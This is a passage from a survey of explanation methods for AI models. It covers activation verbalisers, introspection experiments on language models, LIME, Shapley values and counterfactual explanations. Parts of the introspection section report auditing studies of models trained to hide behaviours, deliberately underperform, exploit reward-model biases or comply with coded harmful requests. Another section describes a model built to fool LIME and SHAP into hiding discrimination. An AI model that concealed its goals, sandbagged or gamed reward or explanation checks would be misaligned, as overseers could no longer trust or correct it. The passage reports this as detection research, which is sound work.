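An explanation that only repeats the input doesn't help someone who can read the input. Bazzani and Mossing therefore looked for information that a model represented internally but couldn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It usually did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may be limited to information the target model is bad at putting into words.

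Reasoning is harder to recover. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) had open models answer maths problems without writing any working, then looked for the working in explanations of the models' activations. Gemma got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right. For 76% of these, the explanation at least hinted at a method that might have led to the answer, but only 16% of the explanations resembled a chain of reasoning. When Gemma's answer was wrong, only 14% of the explanations contained even a hint of a method.

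Those hints might also be guesses. Hu and Greenblatt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problems and had it make up explanations without seeing any activations. The best of ten made-up explanations reconstructed the activation as well as the real one did. A verbaliser that can recover the problem and the answer could likewise be making up plausible steps between them.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tools help a reader predict behaviour. In one case, Gemma misjudged the range of a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1. For many such cases, they gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour, a form of counterfactual simulation. Some agents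 could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, but they predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation.

The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's text stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their cases were simpler than the ones auditors care about, and that auditors often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its answer. They still conclude that a causal claim based on these tools is only suggestive until someone changes the prompt or the activations and observes the result. Language models read the explanations in both this test and the auditing game, so it is not yet known how well people would do with them.

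## Can a language model report accurately on itself?

Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles are only useful to people who can get at a model's activations. It would be much easier to ask the model. In *Introspective Interpretability*, the researcher Belinda Li imagines a chatbot that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux and a user who simply asks it what led to the diagnosis. (The post carries the date February 2024, but it discusses papers from late 2025, so Li probably wrote it in February 2026.)

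Language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can describe their inner workings convincingly even when the description has no connection to those workings. To check whether a description is accurate, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, which they usually create by changing the model themselves.

### What a self-report has to show

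*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets a strict test for introspection with four conditions: accuracy, grounding (the report depends on the internal state it describes), internality (the model didn't infer the state from its own earlier text) and metacognitive representation.

Metacognitive representation is the hardest condition to test. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model more likely to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is accurate and grounded, but it fails this condition because nothing in the model had registered a thought about love before it produced the word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that a model meets this condition.

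Li combines three requirements. Self-consistency means the model's description of itself matches its behaviour or mechanisms. If the chatbot changes its diagnosis whenever the user suggests another, it should report that the suggestion influenced it. Causality means that changing the model's behaviour or mechanisms changes its self-description, and vice versa. If developers train the chatbot to defer less, its description should change. If they train it only to describe itself as ignoring suggestions, it should start to ignore them. Privileged access means the model describes itself better than another model could, given equal resources and the same access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

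An experiment can satisfy one definition and fail the other, because Lindsey's doesn't mention comparing the model with an outsider and Li's doesn't require the model to represent its own states. Most early experiments tested privileged access, because researchers can measure it by comparing the model's accuracy about itself with an outside model's.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model whether its answer would be even or odd if it were given a certain series of numbers to continue. In a separate conversation, they gave it the series and checked its prediction. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could produce the answer itself just by continuing the series as usual. The model also had to reply without writing out any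 reasoning.

Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained the models on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test for privileged access, researchers trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama 70B's behaviour as Llama itself had received. GPT-4o was the more capable model, but Llama predicted its own behaviour better by 17 percentage points. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no questions about itself, and the model's predictions about itself shifted towards its new behaviour.

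Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may do this by self-simulation. The model works out internally what it would answer, then whether that number is even. This would be real access to something internal, but it wouldn't explain why the model gives the answer it does. It also has limited practical value, since a person can usually run the model on the series and check the answer. The method failed on tasks with long outputs, such as stories, where a shortcut would have been most useful.

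A similar model might have the same advantage as the model itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested this with grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which gives researchers a direct measure of what it has learned about grammar. They compared this measure with the model's answers to questions about the same sentences, taking into account how similar the models were to each other. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, given that every model is most similar to itself.

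This changes the explanation for Llama's 17-point lead, though the lead remains. Llama may predict itself well for the same reason an identical twin would predict it well. By Li's definition, that could still count as privileged access if the only available outsiders were unlike the model.

### When the answer is in the text

Song and other researchers later re-examined the claim that a model can report its own temperature setting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result. Whatever the real setting was, the model generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same text judged the temperature equally well.

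Information that seems to be hidden in the activations can also be inferred from the text. Ji-An and colleagues chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences by whether they scored high or low along it. They showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the experiment and compared the model with a simple classifier that used only the numbers representing the words before the first layer. The classifier matched or beat the model. In another version, they chose the direction by training a probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that the direction no longer matched an obvious property such as whether an action was immoral. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common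 label.

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control these activations on request, but a model could succeed in their test by writing a different sentence. Aoki and colleagues had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn based on their activations. The models could raise the score only by changing their internal processing. Some settings showed significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

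### Reporting what it weighs

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to a person who wants to know the reasons for a decision. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a type of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. He gave each of five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, a weight between −100 and 100, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

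Suppose only two attributes mattered, with weights of 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. A condo that scores 0.9 and 0.5 on these would total 72 − 20 = 52, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 would total 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth would choose the first. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character but never showed the models the weights.

They then gave the models new choices and used their answers to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. The original models, which had not been trained on example choices,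 scored 0.10 and −0.01.

After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had before the experiment.

This is much closer to an explanation than predicting whether a number will be even, but a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. A user who relied on the report for one attribute could easily be misled. Plunkett and colleagues also explicitly leave open whether the models introspected. Training a model to make risky choices might separately teach it to call itself a risk-taker, which it could then do without consulting whatever produces its choices.

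Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, then looked for the source of the reports. They trained open Qwen3 models of several sizes in the same way. All of them learned the choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. After training, two smaller models' reports correlated negatively with their choices.

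At one point in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A user who saw only the choices would have had little reason to suspect that the reports were so much less accurate at the earlier stage.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models that made almost equally good choices. In each pair, only one model reported accurately. They used a gradient-based form of activation patching to estimate how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. In the accurate models, the patterns of contributions to choices and to reports had an average similarity of 0.34 (identical patterns would score 1), compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Both groups relied most on layer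 38 for reports, but for choices the accurate models relied most on layer 38 and the inaccurate ones on layer 49.

One explanation is that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for later layers to put it into words. In a further experiment that supports this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences more accurately when the researchers trained only its early layers. These results make it hard to explain the accurate reports as recitation, at least for simple preferences that researchers have put into the model.

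### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment, called concept injection, changes a model's state while it is running:

1. Record the model's activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average activation for the same prompt with other words. The result, v, represents the concept of dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
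3. While the model reads the question and answers, add the concept to its activations at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

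Lindsey reports that the model usually failed. It often missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its answer or garbled it. When he injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When he didn't explain the set-up and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. Even in successful trials, he could check only whether the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. The model also described injected thoughts as intense or unnatural, but it may have made those descriptions up.

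In another experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model more often said the answer was intentional. Injecting it after the answer didn't have this effect.

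The model therefore judges whether a word was its own by drawing on its earlier activations as well as rereading the conversation. But when it accepted "bread" as intentional, it invented a reason why bread had come to mind, so the same answer contained a claim that depended on the model's internal state and a confabulated explanation.

### Detecting something without knowing what

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer yes when asked about injected thoughts, but also when asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had run a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes explains the result in the small Llama model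 but not in his.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 32%. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

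When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" three times out of four, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to that concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Two further results suggest how Qwen comes to name the right concept. When the injection stopped before the answer began, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often if the injection was at a later layer. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, in some settings after about 43 words instead of 12. It seems that the model detects something unusual, and the continuing injection then pushes it towards the right word. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account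 of people who notice a reaction in themselves and make up its cause. Lindsey also continued the injection during the answer, so some of Claude's correct names could have arisen the same way.

Even detection depends heavily on the set-up. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At layers where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed in 29% of answers under one setting that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald nonetheless conclude that the models introspect, because Qwen claimed to detect real injections more often than it made the claim about hands.

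A model may detect an injection without reporting it. Lederman and Mahowald found that when the models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without one, but later layers suppressed this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tension between introspection and the mechanisms models use to refuse requests. A model that has learned to deny having thoughts may therefore understate what it can detect.

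Singh and colleagues question whether "detecting an injection" is the right description. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activations were unusual exactly when somebody had tampered with them. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but put an instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test also labelled many of these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

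They couldn't run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey used. A model that confuses the two sources may still be capable of introspection, since a person can notice a strange mood without knowing what caused it. But the confusion does weaken the claim that models monitor their activations as such. A one-line program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would also detect injections, and nobody would call it self-aware.

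### How little a model needs to locate an injection

Researchers can avoid the problem of yes answers by asking the model where the injection was instead of whether there was one. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, got 89.6% right, where guessing would give 11.1%.

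That result is weaker evidence of introspection than it sounds, because the task is easy. A simple probe on the activations at the end of the prompt got 99.1%. On a version of the model from early in its training, the probe already reached 98.3% while the model's answers were still at chance. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe got 37.2%. A large disturbance leaves traces throughout the later activations of this kind of network, so a model can learn to report its location without any general ability to examine its own processing. The score is also fragile, since OLMo's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered a different layer.

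*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies parts of a model that produce such reports. Some components of the middle attention layers, called gate heads, influence whether the model reports a change, and router heads in a later layer help select the location. Researchers could suppress the report by interfering with the gate heads, even when the router heads were supplying the location. The report therefore has a real internal cause, but that cause seems closer to a specialised mechanism for detecting changes than to a view of the whole system.

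### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't describe their mechanisms well by default, developers could train them to. Li and colleagues trained models to do this, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. In one task, models had to predict what a copy of themselves or another model would output after activation patching. When two models were trained on the same experiments, each predicted its own outputs better than the other model did. Qwen3-8B predicted the result exactly for 64% of the experiments on Qwen, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. For experiments on Llama, Llama scored 49% and Qwen 42%. Without training, both models scored about 5% or less on themselves.

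In another task, each model received a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations and had to describe the texts that activate it. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Qwen3-8B, and better than a Llama model with almost nine times as many weights. It also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

Similarity again explains a good deal. Llama-3-8B, an older relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model almost as well as it described itself. The large Llama also improved considerably when the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and the smaller model's. In the patching task, Qwen scored 60% even without receiving the patched activation, more than Llama scored with it. Some of Qwen's advantage may therefore come from working out what it would answer, as in the experiments by Binder and colleagues.

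The pattern was different in a task about hints. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how the answer would change without it. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, getting 33% exactly right compared with Llama's 18%. Li and colleagues still see a form of privileged access, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other.

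A later experiment with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B found that neither model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. The researchers collected surprising behaviours, such as the randomNum error that disappeared when somebody renamed the function's inputs. They trained both models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Training helped, but Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. Both did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. It isn't clear why this result conflicts with the one on hints.

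An experiment may also find no difference because it was too small to detect one. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) argues that researchers should report how large an undetected effect could still be, instead of only calling a difference non-significant. That would make results like these easier to compare.

Training a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations it learned from may no longer be true. The experiments in *Introspective Coupling* suggest that this matters less than one would expect. Models trained to explain the predictions of similar models often gave explanations that fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to explain. This suggests that they were not only imitating their training examples, because imitation should have produced explanations that fitted those examples best. The effect held for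 refusals and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and survived errors in the training data, but it occurred only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the models' own behaviour.

### Accurate reports that bypass their subject

A trained report can be accurate without depending on the thing it describes. Suppose a neuron in the bank's language model is active whenever an application mentions debt. Developers train the model to report the neuron's activation, and it learns to give a high number whenever the word "debt" appears. Its reports will be right on ordinary applications. If somebody sets the neuron to zero, the model will still report a high number for an application containing the word "debt".

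Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary training often has this result. They trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron, the strength of an attention connection or the presence of a sparse autoencoder feature. The reports were accurate on normal text, but when the researchers replaced the real value with another, reports about many of the later layers were no better than chance.

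They largely fixed this by changing values at random during training and rewarding the models for reporting the new values. The models then did well on normal text and after interference, and they coped better with unfamiliar text such as Bengali. But what the models learned about some neurons didn't carry over to neurons or layers they hadn't trained on. This seriously weakens the hope that training a model on a few kinds of self-report will make it good at all of them.

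### Introspection adapters

If a model can report what its training taught it to do, an auditor may not need to know how it works internally. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built nearly 700 versions of a model, each with a known quirk, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in every context. They then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made these versions describe their own quirks when asked. Auditors can attach the same adapter to a new version whose behaviour they don't know.

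The researchers tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. With the adapter, at least some answers correctly described the behaviour for 50 of the 56 models. In another test, an AI agent investigated the models and submitted ten guesses about each. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best method and 44% with an activation oracle.

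The adapter also helped expose models secretly trained to answer harmful requests written in code. For seven of nine such models, a summary of the answers included the fact that the model had learned not to refuse, although the answers didn't mention the code. The adapter's training had included nothing like this.

However, the adapter produces many false alarms. It tends to make a model with no special training claim peculiarities that come from the adapter's training examples. In one test, 33% of answers from models that deliberately underperformed described something like deliberate underperformance, but so did about 16% of answers from models that didn't underperform. Auditors can therefore use the answers as leads but have to confirm them by testing the model's behaviour.

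The adapter was also better at revealing habits than motives. Anthropic's auditing game used a model that exploits the biases of reward models. When Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on an open copy of that model, the copy reported 16 of its 52 biases but never mentioned that it was trying to get a high score.

The adapter can work even when it is very small, which suggests that it mostly draws out information the model already has. With an adapter, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights described unfamiliar behaviours correctly 77% of the time, compared with 38% for one with 0.6 billion. Without an adapter, models of every size in the family stayed below 10%. However, the adapter was compared with other auditing tools and not with an outside model trained on the same examples, so the results don't establish privileged access.

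### Which claims survive

Language models can do more than imitate human self-description. Some models report preferences that nobody has described to them, and some respond to changes in their activations that are not visible in the text. There is now evidence that accurate reports of trained preferences draw on the same parts of the model as the decisions based on those preferences.

Researchers haven't established that models have a general ability to observe their own processing. Some large models do detect injected concepts, but they may only be sensitive to anything unusual. Privileged access appears in some tasks but not others, and researchers have trouble separating it from the advantage that any similar model would have.

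These successes don't give a loan applicant reason to trust an ordinary chatbot's explanation of why it refused the loan. The accurate reports came from models that developers had trained on a known behaviour, or in answer to questions that researchers could check by changing the model. The applicant can't train or change the model. The models' most detailed statements, such as why "bread" came to mind, were also often made up.

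## What explanations can be built from inputs and outputs alone?

Anyone who can submit applications to the bank's model can change a detail and see whether the decision changes. Several widely used methods generate explanations from such experiments.

Suppose the bank switches to a model that considers only whether an applicant has a steady income and whether they have a clean payment record. Approval requires a score of at least 4.

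| Steady income | Clean record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Refused |
| Yes | No | 2 | Refused |
| No | Yes | 1 | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Approved |

Income alone scores 2 and a clean record alone scores 1, but an applicant with both scores 5 instead of 3. Statisticians call this an interaction. An outsider could discover the whole table by submitting four applications. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the table would have more than a million rows, so explanation methods have to summarise part of it.

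### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds its simple stand-in model in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
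4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, using only a few of the parts. Its multipliers are the scores.

In symbols, the explanation is

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)], where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

In this notation, f is the large model, g is the simple one, z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ lists the parts of x that the copy still has. L measures how badly g approximates f, and Ω(g) penalizes g's complexity. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks.

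For an applicant with a steady income and a clean record, the possible copies are the four rows of the table. If all four have the same weight, the best fit is −0.5, plus 3 for income, plus 2 for a clean record. This gives the applicant 4.5 instead of 5, because a weighted sum can't represent an interaction. If σ is so small that the row with neither fact hardly counts, the fit becomes −2, plus 4 for income, plus 3 for a clean record. Both sets of scores are correct for their setting. In the second set, the scores mean that this applicant would lose 4 points if only the income changed and 3 if only the record changed.

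LIME can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The high-scoring words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism, so such a classifier can't be expected to work on texts from elsewhere.

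The method can only find causes that match the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches one by one won't show that the colour was responsible.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, researchers start with no features, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. The result depends on the order, so they average over all orders. For the applicant with both facts, there are two:

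- **Income first:** income adds 2, then the clean record adds 3.
- **Record first:** the clean record adds 1, then income adds 4.

Income therefore gets (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and the clean record gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features without i, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

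Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of methods called SHAP on this formula. They adapted an older proof to show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three of these properties: the scores and a base value add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual weights can violate these properties. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does the same kind of fit as LIME, but with weights they derived to produce Shapley values. It estimates the values from a sample of combinations, which saves a lot of computation.

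The scores of 3 and 2 add up, but they don't show the interaction between income and a clean record. A different model that always gave 3 points for income and 2 for a clean record would produce the same explanation for this applicant. If the bank lowered its pass mark to 3, it would still refuse people with income alone, because they score 2. Someone relying on the explanation would expect the bank to approve them, because it lists income as worth 3.

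The result also depends on what "without income" means. In the loan example it means having no steady income. But every real applicant has an age, so software can't leave age out and usually fills in values from other people instead. The choice of comparison can change the whole explanation. Compared with someone who has neither fact, the refused applicant with income only gets 2 for income and 0 for the record, so neither number shows why the applicant was refused. Compared with someone who has both, the same applicant gets 0 for income and −3 for the record. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods.

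### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, rather than see scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes describing a small change that would have led to a different decision. In its example, a person was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. In the table's loan example, only the last row leads to approval, so the explanation for the applicant with income only would be "A clean record would have led to approval."

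When there are too many alternatives to try, software searches for

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)],

where x is the real input, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the inputs. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it typically varies. If this is £10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, then a raise of £15,000 counts as 1.5 and one fewer missed payment counts as 1. This distance also favours changing a few features over changing many slightly, which makes the result easier to describe.

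Anybody who can query the model can check a counterfactual more directly than a Shapley value of 3, by submitting the altered application. But a counterfactual covers only one alternative. The applicant with income only doesn't learn from it that income matters too, and so would be surprised to be refused after clearing the record but losing the job.

A counterfactual also differs from the reasons that American lenders must give by law. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes official guidance that lets a lender compare an applicant with the average successful one and report where the applicant fell furthest short. That may identify what counted most against the applicant, while a counterfactual may pick a minor feature that was close to the cutoff. The lender may also give only "length of residence"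 as a reason, without saying that it was too short.

### A range instead of a single point

The nearest counterfactual usually lies just past the decision boundary, so an applicant who falls slightly short of it will be refused again. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, look for a whole region instead. They

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′ + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ,

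where τ is the pass mark, s is a deviation from the advice, and ρ is the largest deviation the advice must tolerate. Suppose that a salary of $50,000 is just enough for a loan and ρ is $2,100. The search returns $52,100, and the explanation is that any salary between $50,000 and $54,200 would lead to approval. The upper figure isn't a limit on who gets a loan, only the end of the range that the method guarantees.

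To find the region, the software starts with the nearest counterfactual and looks for a deviation that would lead to refusal. It moves the point to allow for that deviation, then repeats until it finds no such deviation. With several features, the applicant gets an interval for each and can choose any combination of values inside them. A yes-or-no fact such as a clean record has no useful interval, and the method holds such features fixed. The guarantee applies only to the current model, so it may fail if the bank retrains the model.

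*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart et al., 2026) found that people who saw intervals estimated house prices better than people who saw no explanation, but the types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another.

### Similar and typical cases

The bank could also show the applicant other people's cases. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that explanations for refused borrowers can use real profiles of successful applicants as well as invented ones. The applicant who has the income but not a clean record might see a past applicant who had the same income and a clean record and got the loan. A real case can't contain an impossible combination of facts, but two real people usually differ in many ways, so the applicant has to guess which difference mattered.

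Typical cases can help someone judge the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure to LIME that chooses a small set of cases whose explanations cover the important features without repeating one another. An auditor of the loan model would learn much more from one applicant of each kind than from ten applicants with neither fact.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people tend to apply what they learn from a single counterfactual to unrelated cases and become overconfident. After seeing the successful applicant, someone might conclude that a clean record is always enough, though the model rejects applicants who have nothing else in their favor.

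### Applicants who could not exist

LIME and Kernel SHAP both test the model on inputs that may never occur. Kernel SHAP combines one person's data with another's, so it may produce a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) points out that if a dataset stores occupation as yes-or-no columns, LIME can create people with two occupations or none.

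A model's outputs for such people mean little, because its training didn't prepare it for them. Freiesleben and König note that models trained on the same data and equally accurate on realistic cases give different outputs for unrealistic ones. They accept that strange inputs are useful for finding bugs, but think most people want to know how the model behaves on cases it can handle.

Dishonest developers can also exploit the problem. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model discriminated on real data but appeared unbiased in LIME and SHAP explanations. Such a model can base its decisions on race when the applicants are realistic, and on a harmless feature when it receives the odd inputs that the explanation software sends.

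Researchers can restrict the test inputs to realistic combinations, but then a feature that the model ignores may get some of the credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly criticizes methods for splitting credit between a protected attribute, such as race, and features correlated with it. A postcode could then receive part of the score that belongs to race.

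Counterfactual searches can also produce impossible people. Wachter and colleagues tried one on a network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, coded as 0 or 1. The search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race. When they allowed only 0 and 1, it returned an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. Scaling each feature by how much it varies brought the grades back into a normal range. The search was still informative because the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on it. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race had no effect.

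### Scores that won't stay still

LIME and Kernel SHAP sample their altered inputs at random, so running them twice on the same applicant gives different scores. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two SHAP runs that identify different important features for the same credit decision.

Patel compared the size of these differences with the variation caused by how software records a feature. He trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Without changing the model, he replaced each exact age with the midpoint of an age range, using six different sets of ranges, and explained 120 cases with each set. Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by more than its own random variation in all six versions. LIME's did so in only two, partly because its scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as Kernel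 SHAP's. The quality of LIME's fit stayed almost constant while its scores changed, so a good fit does not guarantee stable scores.

Some of the change in the scores was legitimate, since the model had received a different age. But depending on the version, between 45% and 94% of people got a substantially different SHAP score for age even though the predicted answer stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed, and the top three were typically the same. On this evidence, it is safer to tell an applicant that income mattered more than age than to quote the exact scores.

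### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models. 22 of them almost always used more than one explanation method on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where, according to one explanation, a bankruptcy pushed the model towards refusing, while according to another it pushed the model away from refusing.

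The researchers then compared six methods, LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. The amount of disagreement varied enormously:

- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.
- On the same kind of images, two gradient methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.
- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position.

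Disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 features than on criminal justice data with 7, perhaps because more features can be ranked in more ways.

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

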